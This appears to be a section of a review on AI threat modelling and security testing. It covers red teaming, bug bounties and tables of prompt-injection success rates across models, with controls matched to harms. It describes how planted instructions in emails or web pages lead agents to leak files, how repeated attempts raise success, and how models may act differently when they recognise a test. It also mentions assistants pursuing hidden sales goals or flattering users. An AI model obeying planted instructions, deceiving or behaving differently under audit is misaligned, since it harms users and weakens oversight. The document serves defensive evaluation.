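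Finding threats is useful only if somebody prevents them. In *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught a threat-modelling method to 25 people who defend New York City's computer systems. Each participant had an hour's class and spent an hour applying the method to their own job. The participants proposed 147 defensive measures, 64% of them new to the organisation. Over the next 120 days, measures resulting from the training blocked 541 intrusion attempts, stopped five privileged accounts from being hijacked and led to the repair of three flaws in public web servers.

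That is the best evidence of practical benefit, but the study had no comparison group. The same people might have thought of many of the same measures if they had spent two hours discussing security without any method. In a talk on the study, Stevens also listed "demand characteristics" among its limitations, meaning that participants may have tried to produce the result the researchers wanted.

### Language models as threat modellers

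Recent studies disagree about how well language models do threat modelling, partly because they check the results against different reference answers. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared their own tool, which runs on GPT-5, with an older Microsoft tool that doesn't use a language model. They gave both tools diagrams and descriptions of two applications that programmers had deliberately filled with flaws for training. Their tool's best results covered 65 of the 70 known flaws, compared with 39 for Microsoft's. Microsoft's tool missed all ten of the known flaws in a bank's AI customer-support assistant.

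Adamov and colleagues were testing their own product, and they didn't count false alarms, so a tool that listed every imaginable threat would have scored 100%. The figure of 65 also combines two runs on the bank application, each with extra documentation. With only the diagram, their tool covered 46 of the bank's 63 flaws, and Microsoft's covered 35.

Language models do less well when compared with human experts. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 machine-made threat models with the work of novices and experts. The tools performed poorly, especially at finding the threats that experts found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (Zelenskiy and Sadovykh, 2025) tested three models on 24 systems and concluded that they save time but lack an expert's depth and reliability. Those models are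 now old, and current ones would probably do better.

A cheap way to check an AI-generated threat model is to have another AI model grade it. *ThreatForest* (2026) used a panel of AI models this way and warns that the graders can miss the same threats as the model they grade. For example, the grader and the graded model may both call an assistant safe without considering the operator.

### Trying to make it fail

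Red teaming means having people deliberately try to make a system fail. It tests the actual product, so it can find a missing check that everyone assumed was there, like the one missing in the Instagram takeovers. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft advise testers to start from what a system can do and where people will use it. They found that simple attacks often work and that some of the flaws are old ones, such as an outdated video-processing component that left an AI application open to attack.

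The Microsoft team also examined some problems that threat modelling usually misses. It looked at how a chatbot responds to a user in distress, which involves no attacker, and at how a scammer could use a model to automate fraud, which harms people who don't use the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that red teaming differs from benchmarking. A tester who makes an assistant leak a file has shown that a leak is possible, but not how often leaks will happen.

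Companies can also use red teaming for show. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and colleagues, 2024) found that the term covered very different activities, with little agreement on what to test or publish, and that treating it as the answer to every concern verged on "security theater". Some developers have since published much more detail, but large gaps remain. When VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in 2026, Anthropic had reported tests of planted instructions in four settings and OpenAI in one, while Google had published none for Gemini 3.

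Bug bounties pay outsiders, who don't share the company's assumptions, to report flaws, and they continue after release. They work better for failures that both sides can recognise, such as a stolen file, than for flattery, which a company could dismiss as a matter of taste. A lack of successful reports is only weak evidence that an assistant is secure. Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to attack an assistant had failed. He took this as a sign that developers' training makes attacks much harder, but still advised against deploying a system where a planted instruction could cause irreversible damage.

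Monitoring accounts shows a developer what real people do with the product, including frauds such as those run from Poipet. But monitoring requires the developer to analyse private conversations, and each extra reader adds a way for those conversations to leak. Incident reports let other companies learn from a failure and can prompt wider repairs, as at Meta after the Instagram takeovers, but they come only after someone has been harmed.

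### How often planted instructions work

Developers and security companies now publish the share of planted instructions that succeed against an agent. Results for a single developer's products show how much that share depends on the test.

| What was tested | Who ran the test | Conditions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 using a browser | Anthropic | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, a security firm | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
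| Claude Opus 5 doing office work | PromptArmor, a security firm | Five trials, medium effort | 10.0% |
| Claude Code in Auto Mode | A firm that Anthropic commissioned | 72 scenarios, ten runs each | 0.00% |
| Claude Code in Auto Mode | Johann Rehberger, a security researcher | A targeted attack, small sample | About 60–80% |

The first two results come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the third from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* and the last two from Heaton. The results don't necessarily contradict each other. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, even though none succeeded. But attackers don't choose at random. Rehberger looked for an attack that would work, and 720 failed runs of other attacks gave no information about that one.

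Models differ widely in their vulnerability to attack. PromptArmor's attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. Newer versions aren't always safer. The success rate fell to 33.3% for Grok 4.7, but rose from 31.4% for Kimi K3 to 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, built the test from attacks its own staff had discovered and advertises their high success rates, so these figures may exceed what an ordinary attacker would achieve.

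An attack's success also depends on where the instruction arrives. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of those hidden in outside material, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). That is about one failure in 10,000 direct attacks, but one in 35 hidden attacks, which an email or web page could carry.

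An attack's success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder reports that a strong attack on the older Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower rate of 63% suggests that some attacks or tasks are much harder than others, so repeating a failed attempt often doesn't help. Still, a developer that publishes only the single-attempt rate makes its product look far safer than it is against a persistent attacker.

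Some tests measure the model alone, while others include the safeguards around it. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an attacker that adapted to the defences, the attacker's success rate was 8.0% against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much safeguards reduce successful attacks. Anthropic still described a 1% rate as a "meaningful risk".

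Results are hard to compare over time because the tests change. For example, Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 partly with a new benchmark. Popular benchmarks also leave many kinds of attack untested. Iyer and colleagues divided attacks into 24 combinations of goal and technique, and found that three leading benchmarks covered at most six of them. None of the benchmarks covered attacks that disrupt a service.

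Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether this made the model behave better or worse. The same doubt applies to tests of planted instructions, though this audit wasn't one.

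### Which controls fit which harms

No single control covers manipulation, leaks and fraud, and most controls lack good evidence of how much harm they prevent.

| Harm | Control | Has its effect been measured? |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant sends private files to a thief | Narrow permissions, so that it can't both read the files and send data out | Apparently not in ordinary use |
| A stranger takes over an account | An identity check in ordinary software, outside the model | Not by experiment, but two-factor authentication stopped the Instagram intruders |
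| An agent pays a scammer | The user confirms each payment | Apparently not, though a warning in the user's request reduced successful scams by 24 percentage points |
| An assistant pursues a hidden sales goal | The operator discloses the goal | Yes for telling customers, which made no difference in one experiment; apparently not for a register that auditors can search |
| An assistant flatters a user for weeks | Tests of long conversations, and training that rewards accuracy over approval | Not for the effect on users' lives |
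| A scammer uses an assistant against strangers | Account monitoring and bans | Developers describe the networks they ban, but not how much money this saves |

The argument for narrow permissions is the strongest, even without a field trial. Suppose an assistant reads 1,000 emails with planted instructions and obeys 2% of them. A thief may succeed 20 times if the assistant can send data out, but gets nothing by that route if it can't, however many of the instructions it obeys. Rescorla describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. An identity check outside the model also works however the model behaves.

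The experiment with the two funds suggests that disclosure is weaker when it relies on the customer. An auditor who knows the goal could do more by comparing the assistant's recommendations with and without that goal, as Jiang and colleagues did.

Many users will encounter confirmation before payment more often than any other control, and it would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give participants an agent that proposes mostly legitimate purchases and an occasional scam, then compare how many scams participants stop in the first week and in the tenth. If participants approve almost everything by the tenth week, the confirmation does more to protect the company from blame than to protect the user's money.
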